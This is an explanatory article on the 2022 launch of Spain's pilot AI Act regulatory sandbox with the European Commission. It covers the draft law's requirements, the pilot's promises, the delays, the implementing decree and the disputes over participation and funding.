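# The 2022 launch of Spain's pilot AI Act sandbox with the European Commission

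## Regulatory sandboxes and the AI Act proposal before June 2022

Spain's AI sandbox was a pilot scheme in which selected companies tried out the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, under government supervision before those requirements applied. The Spanish government and the European Commission, the EU body that drafts its laws, presented the scheme in Brussels on 27 June 2022, and it closed in June 2026. When the scheme was presented, the AI Act was still a draft, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and the EU did not adopt until 2024. The companies would therefore be trying out rules whose wording could still change.

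### What a regulatory sandbox is

The term "regulatory sandbox" has no agreed definition, as Madiega and Van De Pol (2022) noted in *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes*, a paper for the European Parliament's research service published six days before the launch. It generally covers schemes in which businesses test new products or services for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The regulator gives guidance and observes the technology closely, and the business learns what it will have to do to comply with the law.

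The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from British finance. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) credits it to Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, developed it into a plan in 2015. The FCA's report to the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox*, proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The scheme opened for applications in June 2016. Over roughly its first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to testing, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned in year one*.

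The British scheme and its many imitators have two purposes. The first is to help new products reach the market. Start-ups offering digital payments or loans faced rules written without such services in mind, and talking to the regulator could save them months of doubt. The second is to teach the regulator how a technology behaves and where the rules fit it badly. These purposes can conflict, because an authority that helps a firm reach the market may find it harder to say no to that firm later.

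Other countries copied the scheme quickly. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) puts the number of jurisdictions with a sandbox at more than 70 by the early 2020s. Despite this spread, the evidence that sandboxes work is limited. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology where a sandbox had opened, but also mixed reports from policymakers on whether competition increased, and she notes that there is little empirical research. Sandboxes also take a lot of regulators' staff time and directly help only the firms admitted. In Britain, two in three applicants were not admitted. Other firms can benefit only if someone publishes what the participants learned.

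Many financial sandboxes relax the rules, but the EU's version for AI would not. The OECD, which advises governments on policy, describes a regulatory sandbox as typically involving a temporary waiver or some flexibility, so that a firm can test under fewer constraints.

### The law that companies would have to follow

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed regulating uses of AI according to the harm they could do. It proposed banning a short list of uses, including systems that manipulate people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Most of the detailed obligations would apply to high-risk systems, the next category down, while systems of low or minimal risk would be left almost alone. Some uses would have to be disclosed whatever their risk level, so that people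 would know when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

The proposal classed AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first covered systems that were safety components of products such as machines, toys or medical devices, or were such products themselves, if the product already needed an outside check before sale. The second covered systems for uses listed in Annex III, which had serious consequences for people's rights, such as ranking job applicants or helping officials examine asylum claims. Classification depended on the purpose intended by the provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For example, a program that helped a judge apply the law to the facts of a case would be high-risk, while one that anonymised court rulings would not.

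The proposal required providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process over the system's whole life. They had to identify the foreseeable risks, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, revise the estimates as data came in from actual use, and take measures until the remaining risk was acceptable. They also had to test against metrics fixed in advance and examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and gaps. Before sale, they had to draw up technical documentation that would let an authority judge compliance, and build in automatic logging.

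The system also had to allow human oversight, so that the person in charge of it could understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting its output, and override or stop it. It had to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attacks such as the corruption of its training data. The instructions for use had to include its accuracy figures.

Before putting the system on the market, the provider would have to show that it met all these requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider would carry out the assessment itself. The Commission chose this approach because the industry was moving fast and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. Remote biometric identification was the exception. The explanatory memorandum refers to third-party assessment for these systems, but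 Article 43 would let their providers assess themselves too if they had applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. AI inside regulated products would go through whatever assessment the product already faced. A provider whose system passed would sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking used on toys and appliances, and would have to repeat the assessment after any substantial change.

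Under the proposal, providers would also have duties after a system was sold. Post-market monitoring would require them to collect and analyse data on how the system performed in use and check that it still complied. They would also have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them.

Before any company had tried to comply, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification would add perhaps €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price.

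The draft AI Act would be difficult to apply because it set goals but left the methods open. Providers could take technical solutions from standards or other specifications, or develop them using their own engineering judgment. The draft did not specify, for example, what level of accuracy was "appropriate" for a program that sorts job applications. Article 10 required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Few real data sets would meet that requirement if it were taken literally, though the recital explaining the article softened it with the word "sufficiently". A large company could hire people to interpret such phrases, but the uncertainty was more serious for a start-up assessing its own product with no standard to follow.

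### How sandboxes came into the draft

In June 2018 the Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which delivered its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* a year later. Ahern traces the AI Act's sandboxes to this document, in which the group called sandboxes an "agile policy-making solution" that could promote innovation "without creating unacceptable risks". The group also thought that sandboxes could build skill in assessing how experimental AI affects fundamental rights. Its proposal thus had the same double purpose as the British scheme, with the addition of fundamental rights.

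In 2020, member states' ministers adopted conclusions on regulatory sandboxes in the Council of the EU. The conclusions list AI among the technologies that need flexible supervision, as the Commission reminded national officials in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a set of slides on the draft's innovation measures. The extent of support outside government is less clear. Ivanova (2021), a Commission legal officer, reported strong support from stakeholders during the public consultation in the presentation *Regulatory sandboxes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The memorandum attached to the proposal describes narrower support, from "certain stakeholders", "especially the Business Associations". The memorandum's account is probably safer to rely on.

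Article 53 of the proposal described the sandbox as a controlled environment for developing, testing and validating innovative AI systems for a limited time before they reached the market. Participants would follow a specific plan under the direct supervision and guidance of the competent authorities, the national bodies that each member state would designate to apply the law. If personal data were involved, the data protection authority also had to take part. If testing revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the risk had to be mitigated immediately, and if that failed, testing had to stop until the problem was under control. Authorities with a sandbox would report every year to the Commission and to a new European Artificial Intelligence Board on what they had learned. The Commission left much of the practical detail, including who could apply and how a company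 would leave the sandbox, to later implementing acts.

According to Ivanova's slides, a sandbox brought "no derogation from the AI requirements". Companies also remained liable for any harm their experiments did to third parties. The main concession, in Article 54, allowed participants to reuse personal data collected for other purposes if the system served a substantial public interest in fighting crime, in public safety and health, or in the quality of the environment. They could do this only if anonymised or synthetic data were inadequate for the task. They also had to keep the personal data in an isolated environment, not use them in any decision about the people concerned, and delete them at the end. Article 55 would give small providers and start-ups priority access to the sandboxes.

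The draft's sandboxes offered advice and supervised practice, but not the relaxed rules that were one of the main attractions of the original British model. This arguably made sense, because the financial sandboxes dealt with old rules that fitted new products badly, whereas the AI Act was a new law written for the products in question, and nobody yet knew which parts of it needed relaxing. Madiega and Van De Pol record complaints from academics and stakeholders about the lack of liability protection for participants, the unclear relation to EU data protection law, and the risk that each country would run its sandbox differently.

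The proposal did not require countries to establish sandboxes. Its recitals said only that national authorities "should be encouraged" to do so, though the law adopted in 2024 made it mandatory. Articles 53 and 54 also had no legal force in June 2022. A government that opened a sandbox then had no authority designated under the AI Act to run it and no AI Act requirements to enforce, and participants could not rely on the special permission to reuse personal data.

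### In what sense Spain's sandbox was the first

Spain's sandbox was the first that an EU member state built around the requirements of the AI Act. The title of the European Commission's announcement, *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022), is accurate only in that sense, because sandboxes for AI products already existed. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* notes that a 2022 publication by the European Parliament's research service listed the UK and Norway as having set them up. Neither country belonged to the EU, and neither sandbox could have had the AI Act as its subject.

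The broader reading still circulated. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, described the pilot as "the first (likely of many)" regulatory sandbox on AI and said that sandboxes let companies build "in the safety of regulatory isolation". This description of sandboxes is closer to the British model than to anything in Article 53.

### The negotiations and Spain's position

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Council and the European Parliament, and by June 2022 neither had settled its own position. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, was a compromise text from the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months at a time. In spring 2022 the Council was still collecting national redrafts of the chapter on standards and conformity assessment, with comments due by 11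 April. In Parliament, the committee draft report of April 2022 asked for more transparency about how sandboxes would operate. Members responded with thousands of amendments, including numbers 2319 and 2326, both to Article 53, which appear in Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Tomislav SOKOL related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

While the proposal was being redrafted, Belgium asked for a practical trial. In comments due in October 2021 and included in a Council of the EU document, it argued that testing the proposal with operators of AI systems and taking account of the results would make the law more feasible and easier to enforce. The Spanish pilot, launched eight months later, had nearly the same rationale.

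Spain was well placed to run a sandbox pilot. Its Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence could run one before any AI Act supervisor existed. Spain created its AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023. Spain's National AI Strategy was also part of its plan for spending EU pandemic recovery funds, so the pilot could draw on money already assigned to the country.

Spain was due to hold the Council presidency in the second half of 2023. The presidency drafts the Council's compromise texts and represents the member states in negotiations with Parliament, so Spanish officials would lead the AI Act talks for the Council if they were still under way. Officials who had spent the previous year watching companies work through the draft's requirements would know better than most which requirements caused problems.

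## The launch of 27 June 2022: aims, promised results, timetable and money

Spain and the Commission presented the pilot at "Bringing the AI Regulation Forward", an event at the Commission's headquarters in Brussels. Thierry Breton, the European Commissioner for the Internal Market, and Nadia Calviño, First Vice-President of the Spanish government, opened the event remotely. Calviño was also Spain's minister for economic affairs and digital transformation, and her ministry included the Secretariat of State that would run the pilot.

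The fullest list of speakers covers only one panel, on how sandboxes could help small firms apply the AI Act. It appears in *CEN and CENELEC engage in the debate on AI sandboxes*, a news item from two of the three bodies that write European standards. Nobody on the panel ran a company that would have to comply with the Act. Cinzia Missiroli, CEN and CENELEC's director for standardisation and digital solutions, spoke about how sandboxes and standards could inform each other. The panel also included Daniel Všetečka of the Czech industry ministry, whose country took over the Council presidency four days later; Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act; and Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms.

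On the morning of the launch, the Commission posted a notice, *Watch the launch of Spanish AI Sandbox*, on the AI Alliance, its online forum for AI policy. The notice offered a live stream, an agenda and a short concept summary, and the organisers promised to share a full concept paper on the forum after the day's discussions. Neither these documents nor the recording appears to be publicly available now. In 2026 the forum's page for the pilot's tag, *Posts tagged with "SpanishAI"*, still listed only the launch notice, though the organisers may have circulated the concept paper some other way. Without that paper, the plan has to be reconstructed from a one-page Commission announcement and from accounts of a parallel statement by the Spanish ministry.

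### What the pilot would do

The Commission's first aim was to bring the authorities that would enforce the AI Act closer to the companies that develop AI. Before the law took effect, they would work out good practices together to guide its application. In Spain, the Secretariat of State would stand in for those authorities until they existed.

The European Commission said this cooperation would also ensure that the law could be "implemented in two years". The phrase probably refers to the 2021 proposal, under which most of the law would apply two years after it entered into force. "Ensure" was a strong word for a pilot of this size, since the readiness of companies across the EU also depended on harmonised standards that nobody had written and supervisors that most governments had yet to appoint.

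The pilot would also try out the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission called this "operationalising" the requirements, which means turning each one into tasks that a company can carry out and an authority can check. Participants would develop, test and validate their systems with compliance in mind. The Commission did not say how many companies would take part, how Spain would choose them or which industries they would come from.

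Conformity assessment was one of two procedures that would come on top of the requirements. A company assessing its own product could misread a requirement and put the product on sale without anyone noticing. In a sandbox, officials could watch how the company decided whether its product complied.

The other was what the Commission called "post-market activities", which fit less easily into a sandbox because the products there would not yet be on sale. A participant could write a monitoring plan, choose which data to collect and rehearse an incident report, but it could hardly show that the plan caught real failures unless customers were already using an earlier version of the product.

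### What companies and authorities would get

The main result for companies would be a guide. The organisers would record what the law required of the participants and how they had met it, then arrange the material into what the Commission called "good practice and lessons learnt implementation guidelines". Small and medium-sized firms and start-ups would benefit most. The Commission expected the guidelines to be "easy-to-follow" and "future-proof", though the second would be hard to achieve while the Council and Parliament were still rewriting the law.

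The second promised result was a set of methods for national authorities to check and follow up on companies' compliance. It attracted less notice than the guide but was arguably just as useful, because in 2022 no official had yet inspected a product under the AI Act. A guide helps a company prepare its documents, but the officials who receive them need to know which ones to ask for, what a satisfactory answer looks like and when to investigate further.

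The Spanish ministry issued its own statement on the same day. The legal scholar Arellano Toledo summarises it in *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo*. The partners the ministry named included the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and Spain's data protection agency and national cybersecurity institute. The ministry also named the AI testing facilities that the EU funds through its Digital Europe programme.

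All member states and the Commission would have access to the results, but confidentiality could limit what those results contained. Arellano Toledo points out that Spain's science law, as amended in September 2022, requires the protocol for a regulatory test bed to include clauses on confidentiality and trade secrets, and expects such clauses to be very important in an AI sandbox. A company's account of how its product failed a test would be the most instructive material, but also what the company would most want to keep private. The guide would therefore have to describe methods in general terms.

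The guide would not have the legal force of a harmonised standard. A provider that followed it would gain no presumption of compliance, and a supervisor in another country could disagree with the guide.

### From legal phrase to guidance: an illustration

The human oversight requirement shows how a phrase in the law could become a tested practice and then a page of guidance. The example and all its numbers are invented and do not describe any participant in the pilot.

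A small company that has written a program to rank job applicants would have to design it for human oversight, because software for selecting staff is on the draft AI Act's high-risk list. According to the Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *El Reglamento Europeo de IA, en resumen* (2022), the Secretariat of State's digest of the draft, such oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after other safeguards. If the program already has a button that lets a recruiter move an applicant up or down the list, the company would need to know whether that counts as oversight.

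The company and the officials start by replacing the phrase with a measurable test of whether recruiters notice and correct the mistake when the program ranks a good applicant badly. They collect 200 old applications and identify 20 that the program ranks far too low because it marks people down for gaps in employment. They agree in advance that recruiters should correct at least 15 of the 20. The recruiters then work through the list as they would on an ordinary day and correct four. The button works, but the recruiters read only the top of the list and never see the mistakes at the bottom.

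The company redesigns the screen so that the program flags every application that a single factor has pushed far down the list and names that factor. The recruiter has to look at the flagged applications before closing the shortlist. In a second trial with new applications, the recruiters rescue 16 of 20.

The company describes both trials in its technical documentation and relies on them in its conformity assessment. It explains the flags in the instructions for use, because under the draft the employer using the program must carry out the oversight. Once the program is on sale, the company tracks how often recruiters overrule it, because recruiters who almost never do so have probably stopped checking.

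The Secretariat of State could draw on this one case to recommend in the guide that oversight be tested with known errors and with the people who will do the job, and that an override button not be treated as proof that oversight works. It could also suggest that supervisors ask any provider of recruitment software for its trial results and record of overrides. The pass mark of 15 would not carry over, because the company and the officials chose it themselves, no article of the draft contains it, and a program that looks for tumours would need a different one.

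By September 2022, when the Secretariat of State wrote its digest, the draft under negotiation contained two provisions that were not in the 2021 proposal. Each participant would receive an exit report on leaving the sandbox, which outside assessors could take into account in a conformity assessment. Participants would also be spared administrative fines if they kept to the agreed plan and followed the authorities' guidance. The exit report would have limited value for the recruitment program, because the company, not an outside assessor, assesses the product.

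### The timetable

Tests were due to begin in October 2022, and the organisers planned to publish the results in the second half of 2023, during Spain's Council presidency. This left a little over three months after the launch to find and select companies and agree a test plan with each, then nine to fifteen months for the tests, analysis and writing. In the illustration, a single requirement took two trials and a redesign. A real participant would also have had to deal with risk management, data, documentation, logging, accuracy and security.

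The budget covered about three years, and the results were expected well before that period ended. The Commission did not explain what the remaining time was for. Revising the guide after the EU adopted the final law would have been a sensible use of it.

Publishing the results during the presidency left open whether they would help to write the law or only to apply it. The Commission mentioned only its application, writing that experience from the sandbox "may be used in preparation of the implementation" of the AI Act. Two days later, the Spanish trade news site ESMARTCITY omitted the word "implementation" and reported that the experience could be used in preparing the regulation itself. Arellano Toledo likewise expected Spain to use its presidency to push for the law's adoption after the experience of the sandbox. Neither the Spanish government nor the Commission promised that the tests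 would change the text.

### Who paid and who decided

The Commission put the budget at approximately €4.3 million over approximately three years and published no breakdown. By the time Spain began approaching companies, the government had ruled out financial help for start-ups, despite calls for it from a technology lobby group, according to Sifted's *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox* (2023). Companies would have to pay for their own engineers' time. When the pilot closed, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gave the same budget figure, although four years had passed since the launch.

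The money came from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, through which the EU gave member states grants and loans after the pandemic. To obtain it, each government wrote a national plan of reforms and investments. Component 16 of Spain's plan was the National AI Strategy, which the Gobierno de España's *Componente 16* (2022) lists as the component's only reform, at a cost of €500 million. An earlier version of *Componente 16* attributes the whole sum to the Facility and puts it at 0.7 per cent of the national plan. The sandbox would take less than 1 per cent of the component's budget. By May 2023 the Gobierno de España (2023) counted 20 measures under the strategy, an average of at least €25 million each, so the sandbox was a small part even of Spain's AI spending.

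The EU provided the money, and Spain chose how to spend it. The Commission assessed the Spanish plan, and member states' ministers approved that assessment in July 2021 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision on the approval of the assessment* (2021). Spain then received its grants in instalments, each on request and after meeting agreed milestones and targets. In December 2023, for example, Spain requested its fourth instalment, and the Commission accepted that it had satisfactorily met 60 of the 61 milestones and targets. The EU was therefore paying for progress on the national plan as a whole and did not commission the sandbox as a separate project.

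The Commission's own announcement describes a pilot "initiated by the Spanish government", and the funding supports that description. España Digital's *AI regulatory and ethical framework*, a page of Spain's national digital agenda, also supports it. The page lists the sandbox among the country's own measures, alongside the planned supervision agency and a seal for trustworthy AI, and says the Commission collaborated on the design. Some accounts nevertheless give the Commission a larger part. Arellano Toledo writes that Spain was "chosen" to host the sandbox, which suggests that the EU held a selection.

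This arrangement let Spain start without waiting for the AI Act, a new EU programme or agreement among 27 governments. But the EU had borrowed jointly to finance the recovery funds, so all its members were backing the debt that paid for a pilot Spain controlled. The other members therefore had a fair claim to see the results.

### The offer to other member states

The European Commission invited other member states to "follow or join" the Spanish pilot, which it said "could potentially become a pan-European AI regulatory sandbox". Any cooperation would take place within its Expert Group on AI and Digitalisation of Businesses.

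A country could follow the pilot by sending an official to meetings and reading the guide, but joining might have meant nominating companies, lending staff or opening a linked sandbox at home. The Commission did not say which. It set no deadline, described no procedure for joining and offered no money. Spain's recovery grants belonged to Spain's plan, so a government that wanted to put its own companies through the tests would presumably have had to find the funds itself. An expert group is a reasonable place to compare notes, but it cannot supervise a company or admit one to a sandbox.

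The phrase "could potentially become" did not commit anyone to a pan-European scheme. On 12 June 2026, the day of the closing event, the Spanish ministry still described the pilot as open to other member states.

### The promises of June 2022

1. Authorities and AI developers would work together in a controlled environment and define good practices for applying the AI Act.
2. Participants would try out the draft's requirements for high-risk systems, along with conformity assessment and post-market monitoring.
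3. Companies, especially small firms and start-ups, would get an easy-to-follow guide to good practice and lessons learned.
4. National authorities would get methods for supervising companies.
5. Tests would begin in October 2022.
6. The organisers would publish the results in the second half of 2023 and give all member states and the Commission access to them.
7. Other member states could follow or join the pilot, which might grow into a pan-European sandbox.
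8. Spain would spend about €4.3 million from its recovery funds over about three years.
9. The organisers would share a full concept paper through the AI Alliance.

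## Responses and the missed timetable, June 2022 to the end of 2023

Standards bodies and lawyers were the first to respond to the launch in print, and most welcomed it. CEN and CENELEC congratulated the Spanish government on a "pioneering project" and hoped its results would feed into European standards. The results could help their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which was working on standards for the field. A committee can write a better standard for human oversight, for example, once somebody has tried to test oversight on a real product.

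In November 2023 the Spanish government wrote this hope into the decree that set up the sandbox, *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, Spain's official gazette. Under Article 30, the Secretariat of State would open channels to the standards bodies so that those bodies could draw on the tests, and participants could try out standards still in preparation. The tests had not yet begun, although the original plan would have had them finished or nearly finished by then.

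Among the lawyers, those at DLA Piper expected the most from the pilot. The firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, compared the draft AI Act to a sandcastle that the EU could remould wherever the tests showed that a rule did not work. It also predicted "with a high degree of certainty" that everyone dealing with AI in the EU would have to follow the practices that came out of the pilot. The Commission had not promised that the tests would change the draft or that the pilot's practices would become mandatory.

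Academics wrote little about the pilot. In 2023, Arellano Toledo found no relevant scholarly work on it and had to rely on official statements. Danai Petropoulou Ionescu's *Playing in the sand with AI*, published in EU Law Live, is subtitled with a question about whether the sandbox was a way forward for participation in risk regulation. The article opens by grouping the pilot with bodies the EU had already used to seek outside views on AI, such as the High-Level Expert Group and the AI Alliance. Who would be allowed to participate came under discussion in May 2023, when the Spanish government published its draft rules.

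In spring 2023, some people working on AI governance proposed using the pilot to try out four measures that went beyond the draft Act: audits by third parties, official evaluation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), a shared database of serious incidents, and red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. A small supervised trial would have been an easy way to learn whether these measures worked, though each would have meant more work for companies that were taking part unpaid. The decree required none of them. Participants had to report serious incidents, and the Secretariat of State could ask for specific tests, but the companies would assess themselves.

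### No other member state joined

No member state appears in the public record as having joined or observed the pilot in 2022 or 2023, or as having declared an interest in doing so. The closest thing to a response is Daniel Všetečka's place on the launch panel, which did not commit the Czech government to anything. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) listed a French company among the applicants when the pilot closed, but a company's application does not involve its government.

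One likely reason is that until November 2023 the pilot had no rules, no participants and no tests that a foreign official could watch. The European Commission had also offered no money and set out no procedure for joining when it issued its invitation.

The rules then limited participation to organisations resident or permanently established in Spain, or groups led by one. Another government could send its own companies only if they had a Spanish base or a Spanish partner to lead the application. Article 20 also required all communication with the Secretariat of State to be in Spanish. These conditions are ordinary for a national scheme but do not suit one that "could potentially become" pan-European.

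The final decree left foreign authorities with a small role. Article 26 allowed them to collaborate with the Secretariat of State on cases within their expertise, and Article 29 allowed the Secretariat to invite relevant authorities as observers. The May 2023 draft had given them a larger role through a monitoring commission on which authorities from other member states could sit, but the final decree has no such commission.

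*Key policies for digitalization during the Spanish Presidency*, a paper by Adigital, a Spanish association of digital companies, reports that Spanish officials thought other member states should follow Spain's example, which would mean opening their own sandboxes. Some later moved in that direction. By July 2024, according to Cullen International (2024), the Danish data protection authority was planning a sandbox on data protection in AI, and its Swedish counterpart was about to take part in one that would prepare public bodies for the AI Act.

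### Why the tests did not begin in October 2022

Spain eventually based the sandbox decree on Article 16 of the start-ups law, Law 28/2022, which allows the government to create controlled test environments. The law dates from 21 December 2022, so it did not yet exist in October or when the organisers announced a start date.

The decree covered how to choose the companies fairly, who could see their trade secrets, and who would pay if a test harmed someone. A public authority has to settle these questions when it chooses a few companies for close official help. But the decree required a long procedure, and it may not have been necessary, since the pilot would waive no rules and companies can volunteer to follow a draft law at any time.

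The government published a draft decree in May 2023, eleven months after the launch. *Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), a client note of 30 May from the law firm ECIJA, began with the word "finally". In July the ministry sent the draft to the competition authority, which took 20 days to report on it. Spain also held a general election that month, and the government stayed on as a caretaker. Caretaker governments in Spain may handle only routine business unless a matter is urgent or in the general interest, so the government had to invoke that exception in the decree. The cabinet approved the decree on 7 November, and it came into force three days later, 13 months after the date set for the first tests.

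Meanwhile, on 2 October, the ministry opened a month-long register of interest for potential participants, described in *Open the pre-registration process for the participation of entities and experts* (2023). Some observers mistook this for the formal call for applications, which did not come until December 2024. Linklaters, in *Spain*, told readers that companies could now apply to take part, although the ministry had stated in its notice that registering gave no preference in the later selection.

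The delay meant that the tests could not help Spain negotiate the AI Act. The Council and Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, under the Spanish presidency, before any company had tested any of the requirements in the sandbox. In November, Lidia Vidal, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*, had doubted that they would agree by the end of the year.

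### From the draft to the decree

Two Spanish bodies examined the draft closely. CECU (2023), a federation of consumer associations, was concerned about the people on whom companies would use the systems, while the CNMC, the competition authority, was concerned about companies that would not be admitted to the sandbox.

CECU first complained that the ministry had cited urgency to justify a short consultation deadline, even though it had announced the project nearly a year earlier. The federation also noted that consumers and other affected groups had no seat on the planned monitoring commission, which was open only to public authorities and international bodies. The final decree did not give them a seat on any other body. It did let the expert advisers help improve the guides, a task that CECU had found missing from the draft.

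CECU's most serious objection was that Spain might test systems the EU was about to ban. The draft followed the Council's version of the AI Act, while committees of the European Parliament had just voted for stricter prohibitions. Software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime was eligible for the sandbox as a high-risk system, but the committees wanted to forbid it. The objection was reasonable, since the Act adopted in 2024 bans such predictions when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. A supervised test could still have shown how such software fails, but a company would have had little reason to spend months adapting a product it could not sell.

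The final decree kept the Council's November 2022 position as its reference text. This gave participants fixed requirements while negotiators were still rewriting the law, but it meant the pilot would not test the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that CECU and the parliamentary committees wanted.

The CNMC's report, *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023), called the sandbox "sui generis", meaning one of a kind. In the CNMC's view, participants would submit early to requirements that were not yet in force. This was the opposite of what ECIJA had told its clients, which was that companies could test without the risk of breaking current or future rules. The sandbox would not help Spain write the requirements either, since they would come from the EU. The CNMC saw its purpose as letting companies and supervisors learn together before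 the law applied.

The government made some of the changes the CNMC asked for. The final decree dropped a preference for public bodies and required each call to publish the weight of every selection criterion. The government kept the residence rule, although the CNMC found the reasons for it weak. In the preamble, the government justifies the rule on grounds of public order and public health, a strange argument when the same AI Act would soon apply in all 27 EU countries.

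The draft decree would have expired when the AI Act entered into force, and the CNMC warned that this could end projects abruptly and waste the participants' investment. The final version lasts for up to 36 months or until the Act becomes applicable in Spain. The Act entered into force in August 2024, four months before the first call for applications, so under the draft wording the decree would have expired before any company could apply.

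### Who could take part and what they would do

Any company or public body could apply as a provider if it met the residence rule and had a system that was on the market or close to it. An organisation that used the system could join only together with the provider. Each provider could enter one system. The Secretariat of State would look for a mix of risk types and company sizes and favour start-ups and small firms.

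The launch had mentioned only high-risk systems. The decree added general-purpose systems, which perform broad functions such as translation or image recognition, and foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The May draft had also listed generative AI as a separate category. The timing suggests that the scope widened because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the launch, and Parliament added rules for foundation models to its version of the AI Act in June 2023.

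The government included general-purpose systems because other companies could build them into high-risk products. The CNMC replied that nearly all the requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, so the sandbox would mainly interest the companies that made those. The decree also required accuracy suited to a system's intended purpose. This was hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can draft a poem or sort job applications and so has no single purpose against which to measure its accuracy.

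A company would have 20 working days to apply after a call opened, and the Secretariat of State would have to decide within 60 working days of publishing the call. Each company admitted would agree a plan setting out which requirements it would work on. It would then adapt its system using draft guides and personal advice, and attend meetings, usually monthly, to compare progress with the other participants.

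After the work, the company would check its own compliance, including its quality management and technical documentation, and submit the documents. If the officials were satisfied, it would defend its assessment before them in person. If not, it would have to correct the problems within three months or leave. The company would also set up post-market monitoring, which it could limit to one or a few customers if the product was already on sale. The decree partly solved the problem of rehearsing post-market monitoring in a sandbox by admitting products that already had users.

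The company also had to report on how the changes had affected the gap between men and women, a requirement that was not in the Commission's announcement or the draft Act. These steps did not replace the legal procedures, and the self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox. Data protection law applied in full, and participants were liable for harm caused by their fault or by a breach of the rules.

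A group of independent experts would help the companies and suggest improvements to the guides. They could come from universities, professional bodies, associations or business, and at least one had to know both AI and another field, such as law or ethics. They could not take part in the sandbox as companies, and they would be unpaid.

### The dispute over money

The companies would not be paid either. ECIJA's note shows that the May draft already included this rule, but it was publicly disputed only when the ministry began recruiting. On 30 October 2023, the day before pre-registration closed, Sifted reported that 52 organisations had expressed interest and 137 experts had volunteered. Carme Artigas, who headed the Secretariat of State, called this "a great success".

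The start-ups were less enthusiastic, though Shakers and Deale had signed up. Nico de Luis, chief executive of the recruitment platform Shakers, said that with some financial support the company could hire one more person to deal with the paperwork and the government. Santi Molins of TalentFY, whose software scores job candidates, said the company had eight employees and no lawyers. Antonio Tripiana of Deale, which matches investors with companies, said developing AI models was hard enough without having to think about regulation as well.

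Justo Hidalgo, Adigital's chief AI officer, asked for a subsidy. Hidalgo expected the process to take months and cost a lot, and feared the expense could push start-ups to take fewer risks or leave Europe. Founders would have to ask their investors to pay for a regulatory team as well as engineers and salespeople. Hidalgo also suggested a quality badge for companies that showed they were fully compliant.

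Artigas refused the subsidy, saying that it would be "discriminatory" and that participants would already gain a competitive advantage by preparing before the rules came into force. Artigas added that companies unable to spare people and time should not take part.

The charge of discrimination has some force if it refers to the companies left out, because places were limited and a subsidy would have given the chosen companies public money on top of free official advice. The charge is weak as an objection to helping small firms in particular. The government's decree already favoured them in the selection, and EU law permits some aid to them. The decree takes its definition of a small firm from the regulation that lists such permitted aid.

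The help would not have had to be expensive either. If, for illustration, ten small firms had each received €25,000 to employ someone for the six months that Artigas expected the first round to last, the total would have been €250,000, or about 6 per cent of the pilot's €4.3 million budget.

The CNMC supported the argument about competitive advantage. It reasoned that taking part was voluntary and cost money, so companies that applied must expect to gain from it. This is true of the companies that applied, but it does not address Hidalgo's problem, because a start-up that expects a large benefit in two years may still be unable to pay a salary next month.

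Nine days later, the preamble to the government's own decree contradicted Artigas, stating that the sandbox creates no competitive advantage because everyone would be able to read the resulting guides. Both claims could be true, since participants would be ahead only until the guides were published. The CNMC had therefore asked for detailed and timely publication, and for enough places to admit nearly every company that wanted one. The decree required a final report but set no deadline for publishing the guides, which would stay confidential until the Secretariat of State chose to release them.

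The value of that lead depended on the timing and content of the final law. Sifted expected the new rules in 2025, but the Act adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk requirements. Participants would therefore have waited longer before they benefited from preparing early, and they would have prepared for a version of the text that negotiators later changed.

Hidalgo got about half of what Adigital wanted in a badge. Companies that completed the programme would receive a certificate of participation and a report on their results, but neither would prove that a product complied with the AI Act. Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act regulatory sandbox* pointed out that the report could be unfavourable and described the scheme as less suitable for small businesses with few resources.

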